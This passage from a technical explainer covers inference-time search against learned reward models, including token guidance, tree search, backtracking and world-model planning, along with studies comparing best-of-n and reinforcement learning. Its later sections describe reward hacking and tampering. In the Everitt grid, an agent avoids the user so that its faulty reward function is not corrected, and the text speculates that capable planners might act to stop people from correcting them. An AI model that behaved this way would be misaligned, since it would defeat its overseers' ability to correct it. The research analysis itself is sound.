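$$s(x, y_{\le t}) = \tau \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\tau} \mid y_{\le t}\right]$$

where the average runs over all the ways the base policy might complete the fragment $y_{\le t}$. This is the label that Zhang, Wang and colleagues use, with $\eta = 1/\tau$. Nobody can compute the average exactly for long answers, so developers train a network to approximate it or something close to it. Controlled decoding, a method from 2023, trains a value function to predict the average reward of the base policy's completions.

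A learned value function can still guide decoding less well than a reward model applied to fragments. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, could not get controlled decoding to work with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With one reward model, stronger guidance quickly lowered the average reward, and with another the best gain was 0.06, which they considered indistinguishable from noise. More training data did not help, and they suspect that the value function failed to generalize to new prompts. ARGS, however, raised the same policy's average reward from −0.24 to 1.87.

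Best-of-$n$ also can't make any answer more than $n$ times as likely, but token-level guidance has no such limit. If guidance doubles the probability of the right token at each of 20 positions, it makes the whole sequence about a million times as likely. Guidance can therefore produce answers that best-of-$n$ would almost never draw, including both good answers and ones that exploit the reward model.

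### Beam search over reasoning steps

Beam search works with larger pieces, such as one line of a solution, and develops several candidates in parallel:

1. The policy generates $N$ candidate first steps.
2. The reward model scores them, and the system keeps the best $b$.
3. The policy writes several continuations of each survivor.
4. The system scores the extended candidates, again keeps the best $b$, and continues until the solutions are complete.

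Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, compare reward models for this purpose on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. They trained all the models on the same data. Their conditional reward model predicts the probability $h_t$ that a solution goes wrong at step $t$, given that all earlier steps were right. The score after $t$ steps is the probability that no step has gone wrong, $(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_t)$. For example, if the first three values of $h$ are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the score is about 0.68.

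| Policy | Reward model | $N=4$ | $N=20$ | $N=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Outcome | 50.7% | 56.8% | 58.1% |
| | Standard process | 51.8% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| | Conditional | 54.1% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Outcome | 38.1% | 38.9% | 36.7% |
| | Standard process | 37.9% | 40.1% | 39.5% |
| | Conditional | 40.2% | 42.1% | 41.0% |

On Qwen, the outcome reward model guided the search about as well as the standard process reward model, although it was trained only on complete solutions. On Llama, widening the search from $N=20$ to $N=100$ slightly lowered accuracy with all three reward models.

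Beam search cannot return to a candidate it has dropped. It can therefore miss the best answer even when the value function is exact, because a value is an average over completions. Suppose one beginning always leads to an answer that scores 0.6, while another leads to an answer that scores 1.0 three times in ten and 0 otherwise. Their values are 0.6 and 0.3, so a beam that keeps only one drops the beginning that can lead to the best answer.

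### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search keeps every partial answer it has generated, arranged as a tree with the prompt at the root, and can come back to any of them. Each round has four stages:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the prompt, the algorithm moves down the tree. At each node it takes the step $a$ with the largest value of
$$\bar{v}(a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N(a)}}$$
where $\bar{v}(a)$ is the average score found so far through $a$, $N(a)$ is the number of visits to $a$, $N$ is the number of visits to all the alternatives together, and $c$ is the exploration weight.
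2. **Expansion.** When the algorithm reaches a node with room for another continuation, the policy writes one.
3. **Evaluation.** A value function or process reward model scores the new partial answer. Alternatively, the policy finishes the answer and an outcome reward model scores the result.
4. **Backup.** The algorithm adds the score to the average of every step on the path back to the prompt, and increases their visit counts by one.

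The square root is large for steps with few visits, so the search occasionally tries steps that look poor. Suppose there are two possible first steps, A and B, and each node can have at most two continuations. After four rounds, the search has found scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 through A and 0.4 through B. With $c = 0.5$, the next rounds go as follows.

| Round | A: average (visits) | A: selection value | B: average (visits) | B: selection value | Choice | New score |
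|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 (3) | 0.94 | 0.40 (1) | 0.99 | B | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.60 (3) | 0.97 | 0.65 (2) | 1.10 | B | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.60 (3) | 0.99 | 0.50 (3) | 0.89 | A | |

In round 5 the algorithm chooses B despite its lower average, because it has visited B only once. It finds a continuation that scores 0.9. A beam search that keeps only one candidate would have dropped B at the start. The other continuation of B scores badly, and in round 7 the search goes back to A.

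After the last round, the system can return the highest-scoring complete answer or take a majority vote over the final answers in the tree. Text is convenient to search because the result of writing a step is known to be the same text with that step added. An agent acting in an environment needs a world model to predict the result of each action.

### How small errors compound

All three procedures use scores for fragments many times per answer. Best-of-n scores each answer once, so the reward model's error enters only once per answer. With token-level guidance, a 100-token answer depends on 100 successive scores, many of them for fragments unlike anything in the training data.

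Rohatgi and colleagues show the effect with a simple example. Answers are strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, the base policy picks each letter with equal probability, and a string is acceptable if it contains no *c*. Ideal guidance would therefore produce every string of *a*'s and *b*'s equally often. Suppose the value function is exact, except that it is 5 percent too high whenever the latest letter is an *a*. Guided decoding then picks *a* 1.05 times as often as *b* at every position. A string of 100 *a*'s is $1.05^{100} \approx 131$ times as likely as a string of 100 *b*'s, though no estimate was off by more than 5 percent.

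The factor of 131 is an extreme case, since most strings contain both letters in similar numbers. At 100 letters, only about 10 percent of the total probability is on the wrong strings, but this rises to about 78 percent at 10,000 letters. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that in this example the misplaced probability grows at least in proportion to the square root of the length, until most of the total probability is misplaced.

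The errors multiply because the estimates are inconsistent with one another. In an exact value function that averages $e^{r/\tau}$ or a similar weight, a fragment's value equals the average value of its continuations under the base policy. If the estimates also have this property, the errors at successive steps cancel, and only the error at the final step remains. Training a network to predict values by regression does not guarantee this property.

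An estimate can also lag by one token. In another of their examples, the value function gives each fragment the value it had before its last token was added. Every possible next token then gets the same score, so guidance has no effect and the system samples from the base policy. The scores still show whether the previous token was a mistake, but the system can use this information only if it can delete that token.

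### Backtracking

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) measures how much deleting tokens can help. The experiment starts just before points where a trained language model is known to have made an error. The model completed the text correctly 33.1 percent of the time when it continued from there, 36.6 percent when one token was deleted first, 59.1 percent with four deleted, and 79.0 percent with eight. The problem evidently began several tokens before the visible error. The test supplied the points at which to go back, but a deployed system would also need to detect them.

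Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, a sampling algorithm that can backtrack. At each step, it leaves the text unchanged with probability one half, and otherwise either adds a token or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a token is the base policy's probability for it times the estimated value of the longer text, as in ordinary guidance. The weight for deleting is the estimated value of the current text. The algorithm is therefore likely to add a token when the current text looks poor compared with its continuations, and to delete one when all the continuations look worse.

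These weights are chosen so that errors at intermediate steps do not accumulate. In the long run, the time the system spends at a complete answer is proportional to that answer's base probability times the weight of its final score. Errors in the value function change how long the system spends on fragments, but not the relative frequencies of complete answers. This guarantee requires the exact final score and a bound on the relative error of every intermediate estimate. In the basic version, the number of moves needed to produce a complete answer grows roughly with the cube of its length.

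When a learned reward model supplies the final score, VGB corrects only the value function's errors in predicting that score. If the reward model overrates an answer, VGB returns it as often as the KL-optimal policy would.

In experiments with trained value functions, VGB came closer to the ideal distribution than token-level guidance on the letter task, and its advantage grew with length. Results were mixed on a more realistic task, in which Rohatgi and colleagues had a small Qwen model write test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the ideal distribution of lengths better, with an error of 70 against 92, but it did no better on the types of test case and produced almost the same share of distinct test cases.

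### When tree search beats best-of-n

In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) study how the question, the number of samples and the search settings affect the result. They compare methods that use a reward model with majority voting, which doesn't need one. The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and the harder OlympiadBench, when a process reward model guides best-of-n and Monte Carlo tree search.

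| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | Qwen2.5-3B, Olympiad | Llama3.1-8B, MATH | Llama3.1-8B, Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 64% | 31% | 57% | 16% |
| Best-of-n | 61% | 34% | 62% | 23% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71% | 31% | 57% | 19% |
| Beam search | 73% | 34% | 56% | 15% |

On MATH, searching within the answer scored about ten points higher than best-of-n with Qwen, but about five points lower with Llama. Neither approach is better in general, even on the same problems with the same reward model.

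Li and colleagues sorted questions into five difficulty levels by how often the policy answered them correctly in 10 attempts, much as Snell and colleagues had done in 2024. With 32 samples per question, best-of-n did worse than majority voting on the easiest questions and better on the hardest. Tree search with 32 rounds showed the same pattern when the reward model made the final choice. The pattern is partly due to how the questions were sorted. The policy gets the easiest questions right at least nine times in ten, so majority voting almost never fails on them, which leaves a reward model little room to improve. On the hardest questions the correct answer is rare, so majority voting usually selects a wrong one.

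More samples made the correct answer more likely to appear, but accuracy soon leveled off. Li and colleagues found that, as they added samples, the selected answer changed from correct to incorrect more often with reward models than with voting. Most of the highest-scoring wrong answers were rare, appearing fewer than five times among the samples. They attribute this to the reward model's training pairs, which cover only common kinds of answers and so leave its scores less reliable on unusual ones.

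Search settings that produce more unusual answers should therefore perform worse, and they did. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, steadily lowered the accuracy of best-of-n. The accuracy of majority voting and the share of questions with at least one correct sample stayed stable except at high temperatures. Tree search worked best with about five continuations per node and a depth of only three to five steps. More branching makes the search more likely to find the right solution, but it also produces more unusual fragments that the reward model can score wrongly.

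### Strong guidance and how to limit it

Khanov and colleagues found that the average reward fell beyond a certain reward strength, probably because selecting each next token for a high score led to poor answers overall. Wang and colleagues found a failure that a developer monitoring only the reward would mistake for improvement. They ran ARGS on Qwen3-8B with strengths from 0.5 to 2, generated answers to 1,000 prompts, and had GPT-4 compare 300 of them with the base policy's answers. At a strength of 0.5 there was no sign of reward hacking. As the strength increased, the average reward kept rising, but the share of comparisons that ARGS won or tied fell below 40 percent.

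Capping the reward for each token reduced the problem. With caps of 5 and 2, the average reward was lower, but at the higher strengths ARGS won or tied against the base policy more often than without a cap. The cap of 2 prevented reward hacking throughout the range of strengths. A cap limits how far a very high score can raise a token's probability. If scores lie between 0 and 2, for example, guidance at strength 1 can change the odds between two tokens by at most a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. The limit applies to each token separately, so the total change over a long answer can still be large.

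Capping also discards information, because every token above the cap gets the same score. In another of their tests, a cap reduced the average reward of controlled decoding from 3.10 to 2.96, almost the same as the base policy's 2.95. The average reward of ARGS rose slightly in that test, from 3.26 to 3.29.

Another option is to intervene at only a few positions. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes GGRO, a method that monitors the base policy's uncertainty about the next token. When the uncertainty passes a threshold, GGRO chooses a token to insert using the reward model's gradient, which indicates how changes to the text would affect the score. The policy then continues generating until the next uncertain position. GGRO repeats this a few times for each segment and keeps the highest-scoring version.

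Lin and Zhang compared the methods on MMLU-Pro, a demanding set of exam questions, using Llama models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. The figures are averages over four runs, and the times are for 100 questions.

| Method | Accuracy, 8B | Accuracy, 3B | Time, 8B (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 44.1% | 39.5% | |
| ARGS | 51.4% | 37.3% | 1,455 |
| Best-of-64 | 52.5% | 44.2% | 1,293 |
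| GGRO | 54.0% | 44.6% | 367 |

GGRO beat best-of-64 by 1.5 points on the larger model and by 0.4 on the smaller one, where the runs varied by about a point. The time saving is much clearer. The smaller model did worse with ARGS than without guidance.

Lin and Zhang also varied the amount of computation. As best-of-n went from 2 to 48 samples, its accuracy rose and then fell, while its reward kept rising. As GGRO went from one to eight refinements per segment, its accuracy kept rising and its reward leveled off. Lin and Zhang interpret this as evidence that GGRO resists reward hacking. The result may also reflect an easier test, since GGRO never chose among more than eight versions of a segment.

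The gradient contributed little on MMLU-Pro. When Lin and Zhang removed it, so that GGRO only sampled segments from the base policy and kept the best, accuracy fell from 54.0 to 52.9 percent, still slightly above best-of-64. The gradient mattered more when an attacker had already written the start of a compliant answer to a harmful request. Those attacks succeeded 26 percent of the time with the gradient and 38 percent without it. After such an opening, the base policy rarely generates a refusal, so a method that only selects among its continuations has few good ones to choose from.

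## Planning in agents with a learned reward model

A world model lets an agent simulate actions before taking them. It is usually a neural network trained on records of past behavior to predict what happens next, given the current situation and an action.

### The planning loop

A planning agent repeats five steps:

1. The planner proposes several sequences of $H$ actions each.
2. The world model predicts the state after each action, starting from the current situation.
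3. The reward model scores the predicted states, and the planner adds up the scores. It may also add a value function's estimate of the reward to come after the last step.
4. The agent carries out the first action of the highest-scoring sequence.
5. The agent observes what really happened and plans again from there.

Engineers call this loop model predictive control. At each round, the planner is looking for the sequence that solves

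$$\max_{a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k \, r(\hat{s}_{k+1}) + \gamma^H V(\hat{s}_H), \qquad \hat{s}_{k+1} = f(\hat{s}_k, a_k)$$

where $f$ is the world model, $\hat{s}_0$ is the current state, $r$ is the reward model and $V$ is the value function. The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Without $V$, nothing after step $H$ affects the choice. A planner that looks 10 steps ahead would then give the same score to standing still and to walking toward a reward 20 steps away.

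The simplest sampling planner is random shooting. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, used it for an agent that collects apples in a 3D game:

1. Draw 128 random action sequences of 100 steps. Each one turns left or right for a random number of steps and then walks forward.
2. For each sequence, predict the 100 images that the agent would see.
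3. Score each image with the reward model and add up the scores, with a discount of 0.99 per step.
4. Carry out the first 50 actions of the best sequence, then start again.

This is best-of-128 sampling with a random action generator as the base policy, so a single round can make any sequence at most 128 times as likely. An episode of 900 steps has 18 rounds, and their limits multiply to about $10^{38}$, so the limit on best-of-n offers almost no protection over a whole episode.

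The cross-entropy method searches more extensively than sampling once. It keeps the few action sequences with the highest predicted reward from the first draw, fits a probability distribution to them, draws new sequences from that distribution, and repeats. A planner can also adjust the actions step by step along the gradient of the predicted reward.

Planning requires a lot of computation for each decision. With 50 machines running predictions in parallel, the apple agent took about 15 minutes to play an episode that takes a person about 15 seconds.

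### Feedback on outcomes that have not happened

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* lists advantages of agents with a world model, including that they can discover unacceptable outcomes during planning. A driving agent, for example, could predict that a maneuver ends in a crash and reject it. But the reward model must give the predicted crash a low score, and if the agent has never crashed, its annotators have had no crashes to judge. This advantage therefore depends on another that the paper lists, that people can give feedback on predicted outcomes. Leike and colleagues doubted that this would be easy, because they expected videos of unvisited situations to miss important details or make no sense to people. They thought descriptions in words might work better.

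Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, tried it with a method called ReQueST. A generative model, which includes a world model, produces imaginary behavior, a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward model learns from the labels. ReQueST optimizes the imaginary behavior for four different purposes:

- Behavior with the highest predicted reward reveals what the reward model overrates.
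- Behavior with the lowest predicted reward supplies examples of unsafe states.
- Behavior on which several reward models disagree shows where they need more labels.
- Behavior unlike anything labeled so far adds variety.

The users in these experiments were programs with access to the true reward. One task was to move a point across a square to a goal while avoiding a trap. The agent started in the lower left corner during training, far from the trap, and in the upper right during the test, with the trap in its way. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines that collected labels only on real behavior in the training environment, generated either by a planner using the current reward model or by random actions. The baselines never learned about the trap, and their agents failed to reach the goal in the test. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent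 never entered one.

ReQueST also corrected an error that would have led to reward hacking. The initial demonstrations showed good states up and to the right of the starting point, and the reward model extrapolated from them, predicting even higher rewards further in that direction, past the goal. The first reward-maximizing queries landed in the far corner, and the simulated user labeled them neutral, which removed the error before any agent acted on it.

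This test favored ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of motion into the world model by hand, so it had no learned errors, and chose the starting points so that the baselines would rarely meet the trap. ReQueST did no better than the baselines when the agent was tested from its training position. Removing the reward-maximizing queries did not hurt performance on this task, so the other queries were apparently enough to correct the same mistakes.

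ReQueST again beat both baselines on a harder task, a car-racing game with a world model learned from images, this time with no change between training and test. The reward-minimizing queries mattered most, because they showed the car leaving the road, which rarely happened in the other data. At first, the optimizer could choose states freely, and it produced incomprehensible videos that no person could have labeled, as Leike and colleagues had worried it would. The researchers had to start each query from a real image and require every later state to follow from the world model's predictions.

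### ReQueST with human annotators

Rahtz and colleagues replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. In their game, two apples lie in the open and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the agent can fall off the edge of the arena, which counts as unsafe behavior.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the game while trying not to fall, and their 15,000 recordings trained the world model. For the reward model, one contractor spent 10 hours watching 700 short predicted clips and drawing a curve under each to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The curve was supposed to rise as the agent approached an apple and drop to its minimum near the edge. Of the clips, 500 came from random actions and 200 were optimized for high or low predicted reward.

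| Agent | Reward during training | Apples eaten, of 3 | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | Drawn curves | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer in training than the conventional agent |
| ReQueST with simple labels | Good, unsafe or neutral | Barely 1 | |
| Conventional reinforcement learning | True reward | 3 | More than 900 in training |
| Random actions | None | 1 | About half of test episodes |

All of ReQueST's falls during training happened when the contractors made mistakes while exploring. The conventional agent had to fall repeatedly to learn about the edge. It also collected more apples than ReQueST, but that advantage is hard to interpret because only the conventional agent trained on the true reward.

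The agent remained about as safe when Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording containing a fall and retrained both models. The world model had no examples of falling, but it could still predict the agent getting close to the edge, which the reward model had learned to score low. This works only when the agent visibly approaches danger before reaching it. They give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where opening the gripper is the only step between the safe state and a broken cup.

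A planner may also predict a bad outcome and still not avoid it. Leike and colleagues point out that a larger reward later can outweigh a penalty, and suggest blocking some actions outright. In the apple game, a step near the edge cost about one point, while a hand-written bonus gave 100 points for eating an apple. A plan that followed the edge for 20 steps to reach an apple could therefore have the highest total.

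### Adapting to a changed reward model

Like best-of-n sampling, a planner uses a corrected reward model at its next decision, without retraining the policy. In the apple game, training the reward model took about an hour on one graphics processor, while training the world model took about two weeks on eight. The world model does not depend on the reward, so it can be reused for later tasks.

The value function slows adaptation to a corrected reward model because its estimates of future reward still reflect the old one. Leike and colleagues note that the agent can recompute these estimates from the world model's predictions, without acting in the environment. The ReQueST agents had no value function, so they avoided this problem but ignored everything beyond their planning horizon.

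Neither ReQueST experiment compared how quickly planners and trained policies adapt to a new reward model. The planner's advantage in speed follows from how planning works, since a planner can use the new model at its next step, whereas a trained policy needs further training first. For the same reason, a planner can exploit a fault in the new model sooner.

### Judging the future with the current reward model

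The last advantage on the list concerns reward tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze when an agent has an incentive to tamper. In their example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user corrects the mistake if the agent passes the user's square. The agent can also change the reward function itself by stepping on two other squares. One switches the reward for rocks between $-1$ and $+1$, and the other does the same for diamonds.

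Let $\theta_t$ stand for the reward function in force at time $t$. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximizes the rewards it will actually receive, $\sum_t R(s_t; \theta_t)$. In the grid, it does this by making both payments positive and then collecting everything. A planner can instead score all future states with the reward function it has at the time of planning, $\theta_k$:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(s_t; \theta_k)$$

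The agent now gains nothing directly by stepping on the squares that change the rewards. The planner predicts this change, but it still scores outcomes with the current reward function, which gives reward only for what ends up in the goal area.

The agent still has an indirect incentive to prevent changes to its reward function, because after a change its later actions would serve the new function, which is bad by the standard of the current one. Whether this incentive affects the agent depends on how it predicts its own later actions.

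| Agent | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Makes both payments positive and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Scores with the current function and expects its later actions to follow any new one | Avoids the user, protects its faulty function and collects rocks |
| Scores with the current function and plans as if its later actions will follow it too | Passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

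Planning with the current reward function does not by itself make an agent accept correction. An agent that protects its reward function would be preferable if accidental changes to that function were the main danger, but a faulty learned reward model is a good reason to choose one that does not protect it.

The argument also depends on assumptions about the reward function. It must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it, the agent might change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in force. These two assumptions are enough for the agent that ignores future changes. For the other agent, Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must carry no information about how the environment works. Otherwise the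 agent might alter it to learn from the user's reaction.

Even when these assumptions hold, an agent can tamper with the information that reaches the reward function. Everitt and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to have arrived without moving. Scoring the future with the current reward function does not prevent this, because that function would also give the false position a high score. One remedy they discuss is to reward the agent's internal estimate of the state instead of its raw observations. If the car's estimate accounted for the bug, the car would gain nothing from the false position. But the reward function has to interpret the estimate correctly, which may be difficult when the estimate is the activity of a neural network.

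Rahtz and colleagues tested tampering in a second version of the apple game. The distance between two red blocks in the arena determined the reward sent to the conventional agent. That agent learned to push the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high level for the rest of the episode, and it barely collected apples. The ReQueST agent scored predicted images with its own reward model, so moving the blocks could not raise its score in this way, and it was the only agent that managed the task. But the contractors had also marked closeness to a block as bad, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from scoring with the current reward model and how much from this penalty.

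### Errors in two models

Best-of-n sampling exposes a system to the errors of its reward model. A planner is exposed to the errors of its world model as well. Suppose a plan would really lead to state $s$, but the world model predicts $\hat{s}$. If $u$ is the true reward, the difference between the plan's score and its true reward has two parts:

$$r(\hat{s}) - u(s) = \underbrace{u(\hat{s}) - u(s)}_{\text{world-model error}} + \underbrace{r(\hat{s}) - u(\hat{s})}_{\text{reward-model error}}$$

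For example, a robot has to deliver a tray of glasses and considers three plans.

| Plan | True reward of the real outcome | True reward of the predicted outcome | Score | World-model error | Reward-model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the table | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Through the next room | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Across the wet floor | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | +0.5 | +0.30 |

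The planner chooses the wet floor. The world model failed to predict that the robot would slip, and the reward model overrated the predicted outcome, perhaps because the robot arrives quickly. Fixing either error would have made the planner go around the table instead. The wet floor would have scored 0.4 with a perfect world model and the same reward-model errors, and 0.6 with a perfect reward model and the same world-model errors.

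A planner compares many action sequences and picks the one with the highest total predicted reward, so it tends to find plans where errors in the world model and the reward model both inflate that total by a lot. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) describes planning as effectively an adversarial attack on the agent's own world model. In its example, the task was to raise production in a simulated chemical reactor with three valves from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. A gradient-based planner using a learned model of the reactor changed the valve settings abruptly, and the reactor's behavior departed far from the prediction. The target was a known production rate, so the failure did not come from a learned reward model.

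In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) make the same point about planning in general. They write that strong optimizers exploit learned models, and that the resulting plans often look more like adversarial examples (inputs constructed to make a neural network fail) than like good behavior. They say this is why many agents that plan with learned models use simple methods such as random shooting or the cross-entropy method. A weaker search finds fewer plans that score well because of the model's errors, but it also finds fewer good ones.

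Frequent replanning limits the damage from world-model errors. Each new plan starts from a real observation, so a wrong prediction about the next few seconds does not carry over into later plans. Replanning does not correct a reward model that overrates a real state, because the planner uses the same reward model every time.

In the apple game, the errors of the two models were hard to separate. Rahtz and colleagues found that apples appeared and disappeared in the predicted images, long predictions sometimes dissolved into patches of color, and the predicted rewards fluctuated along with the images. They suspect that the poor images caused most of the reward model's mistakes, and the images also made the contractor's job harder. Video models have improved a lot since 2022, so blur is probably a smaller obstacle now, but a sharp image can still show the wrong outcome.

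These problems were also hard to detect in advance. A reward model's error on held-out clips was a poor predictor of how well the agent would perform, partly because the clips did not represent the states the agent would visit. In the end, Rahtz and colleagues chose their reward model's settings by running agents in the real game. They acknowledge that this would not be possible where a failed test could hurt someone.

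### Planning by sampling likely behavior

Janner and colleagues propose to restrict the planner to plans that resemble recorded behavior. Their system, Diffuser, learns a probability distribution $p(\xi)$ over whole trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions together. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps until a plausible trajectory remains. A second network predicts the total reward of a trajectory, and its gradient nudges each step toward higher reward. The aim is to sample from

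$$\tilde{p}(\xi) \propto p(\xi) \, e^{r(\xi)}$$

where $r(\xi)$ is the total reward. This has the same form as the KL-optimal policy, with recorded trajectories in place of the base policy's answers. A plan needs both a high reward and a reasonable probability under $p$, so the bizarre valve settings from the reactor example would be at a disadvantage. The agent still carries out only the first action before it plans again.

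Diffuser predicts all the steps of a plan at once. Janner and colleagues train it on the accuracy of whole trajectories to avoid the small errors that can accumulate over a long plan when a conventional world model predicts one step at a time and feeds each prediction into the next. Diffuser can also join pieces of different recordings, and it produced V-shaped paths after training only on straight ones.

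This makes the predicted outcomes more trustworthy but does not correct the reward model. If the reward model overrates some common behavior, Diffuser will produce more of that behavior. A large enough error in the predicted reward can also outweigh a behavior's low starting probability, as with the KL-optimal policy.

### Harmful plans that the agent has never tried

In the Atari games, annotators could correct an exploit once the agent began to use it. But a planner can put together a plan it has never tried, and if that plan does irreversible harm the first time, the annotators' correction comes too late.

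Planning with a learned reward model can go wrong even if people judge every outcome correctly when asked and the agent plans for the highest predicted reward, as intended. The reward model will still be wrong about some situations unlike those in its training data. A capable planner searches through a huge number of possible futures, and the one with the highest score may well be one where the model is wrong.

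Image classifiers show what such a maximum can look like. When researchers adjust an image to maximize a classifier's "dog" response, the result is a strange pattern rather than a picture of a dog. An agent acting in the world is more constrained because it has to bring about the situation that the reward model overrates. But a sufficiently capable agent could run the same kind of search on its own reward model and then look for actions that lead to the result. It might also predict that people will correct the reward model and include steps to stop them, like the agent in the grid that avoided the user.

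The severity of the outcome depends on how far the highest-scoring situation is from a good one. A reward model could be imperfect and still have its maximum somewhere acceptable. The experiments so far contain only one case of an agent using an exploit it had never tried, and it was harmless. In the 3D game, a hand-written rule gave the agent a bonus for eating an apple when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly fell, as it would when an apple disappeared. The ReQueST agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away, looked back and repeated this to collect the bonus again. The hand-written rule was more at fault than the learned reward model, but the planner found the exploit without any trial and error in the real game.

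ReQueST offers a partial answer, since it shows people the highest-scoring imagined behavior before the agent acts. This prevents harm only if the world model predicts the harmful part of the plan and people recognize it. If the world model leaves out the harm, the clip looks fine. Rahtz and colleagues also warn that future systems may tamper in ways people cannot recognize.

Another possibility is that reward models become reliable enough as they become more capable. They would have to give sensible scores in every situation a planner could find, not just resist small changes to familiar inputs. That may be achievable in principle, because the people who supply the training judgments can often assess unfamiliar situations after some thought. But a reward model that generalized that well might itself need to reason about goals and plans, which could make it dangerous too.

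Developers could also use a detector to penalize any outcome unlike those in the training data. Recognizing that a situation is unfamiliar should be easier than judging whether it is good. However, the planner would then search for situations that score well and that the detector fails to flag, so the detector would need to stay accurate under the same optimization pressure as the reward model. The penalty also changes the agent's goal, because it gives the agent a reason to keep the world as it is even when an unfamiliar outcome would be better.

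A third approach gives the planner a strong prior over plans, as Diffuser does with recorded behavior and the KL penalty does for language models. This reduces the chance of a bizarre plan, but the prior may still give some probability to harmful plans with very high scores. Tightening the prior makes the agent safer but less useful. At the extreme, an agent limited to a few plans approved in advance would be safe if people had checked them properly, but it could never find a better plan than those people had already considered.

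## Experiments that compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning can start from the same base policy and use the same reward model, so experimenters can compare the two directly.

### Human preferences in WebGPT

*WebGPT* started with a policy trained to browse the web and answer questions by imitating people, then optimized it against a reward model in two ways. In best-of-64, the policy researched the question anew for each of its 64 answers. In reinforcement learning, PPO trained the policy on the reward model's score at the end of each attempt, with a KL penalty at every token.

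With the largest model, people preferred the policy trained by reinforcement learning to the base policy 58 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for best-of-64. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to leads of 0.32 and 0.75 points, so best-of-64 gained more than twice as much. Sampling several answers from the trained policy and keeping the best was hardly better than best-of-n with the base policy. Nakano and colleagues therefore left reinforcement learning out of their main evaluations.

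The WebGPT paper suggests several reasons for the result. Best-of-64 used much more computation per question. It could also visit many more websites, and the reward model could then evaluate what each attempt had found. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from the base policy and best-of-n, which may have made it harder for best-of-n to overoptimize it. Reinforcement learning also requires hyperparameter tuning, unlike best-of-n.

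Extra attempts and extra websites would help even if the reward model were perfect and training had gone well. Bad settings would cause a gap between reward and results, and unfamiliar answers would expose errors in the reward model. The experiment does not show how much each of these contributed. However, Nakano and colleagues considered their validation model a good predictor of human preferences only when they were not using reinforcement learning, which is some evidence of reward-model error.

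The size of the gain also depended on the baseline. Nakano and colleagues first found a larger advantage for reinforcement learning over the base policy, but much of it disappeared once they tuned the base policy's sampling temperature and the length of its imitation training.

They give two possible reasons why combining the methods helped so little. Both methods exploit the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimize. Reinforcement learning also makes the policy's answers less varied, so best-of-n has less to choose from. They propose instead training the policy to perform well under best-of-n. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) takes this approach with an objective called max@k, the highest reward among $k$ answers.

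### A reward model as the judge

Measuring overoptimization in detail requires judgments at many levels of optimization, which is expensive with human judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as the judge instead. Their experiment had four stages:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for its instruction-following model InstructGPT, served as the true reward. They call it the gold model.
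2. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers to the same prompts and always marked the answer it scored higher as the better one. The researchers held back 10 percent of the pairs for testing.
3. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the remaining comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and recorded how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

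The policy had already learned from human demonstrations. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues used $n$ to calculate the KL divergence and estimated the scores with the pooling method from *WebGPT*. They shifted all scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

### The two curves

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the base policy. Gao and colleagues measure this movement by $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. The following formulas fitted the gold scores well:

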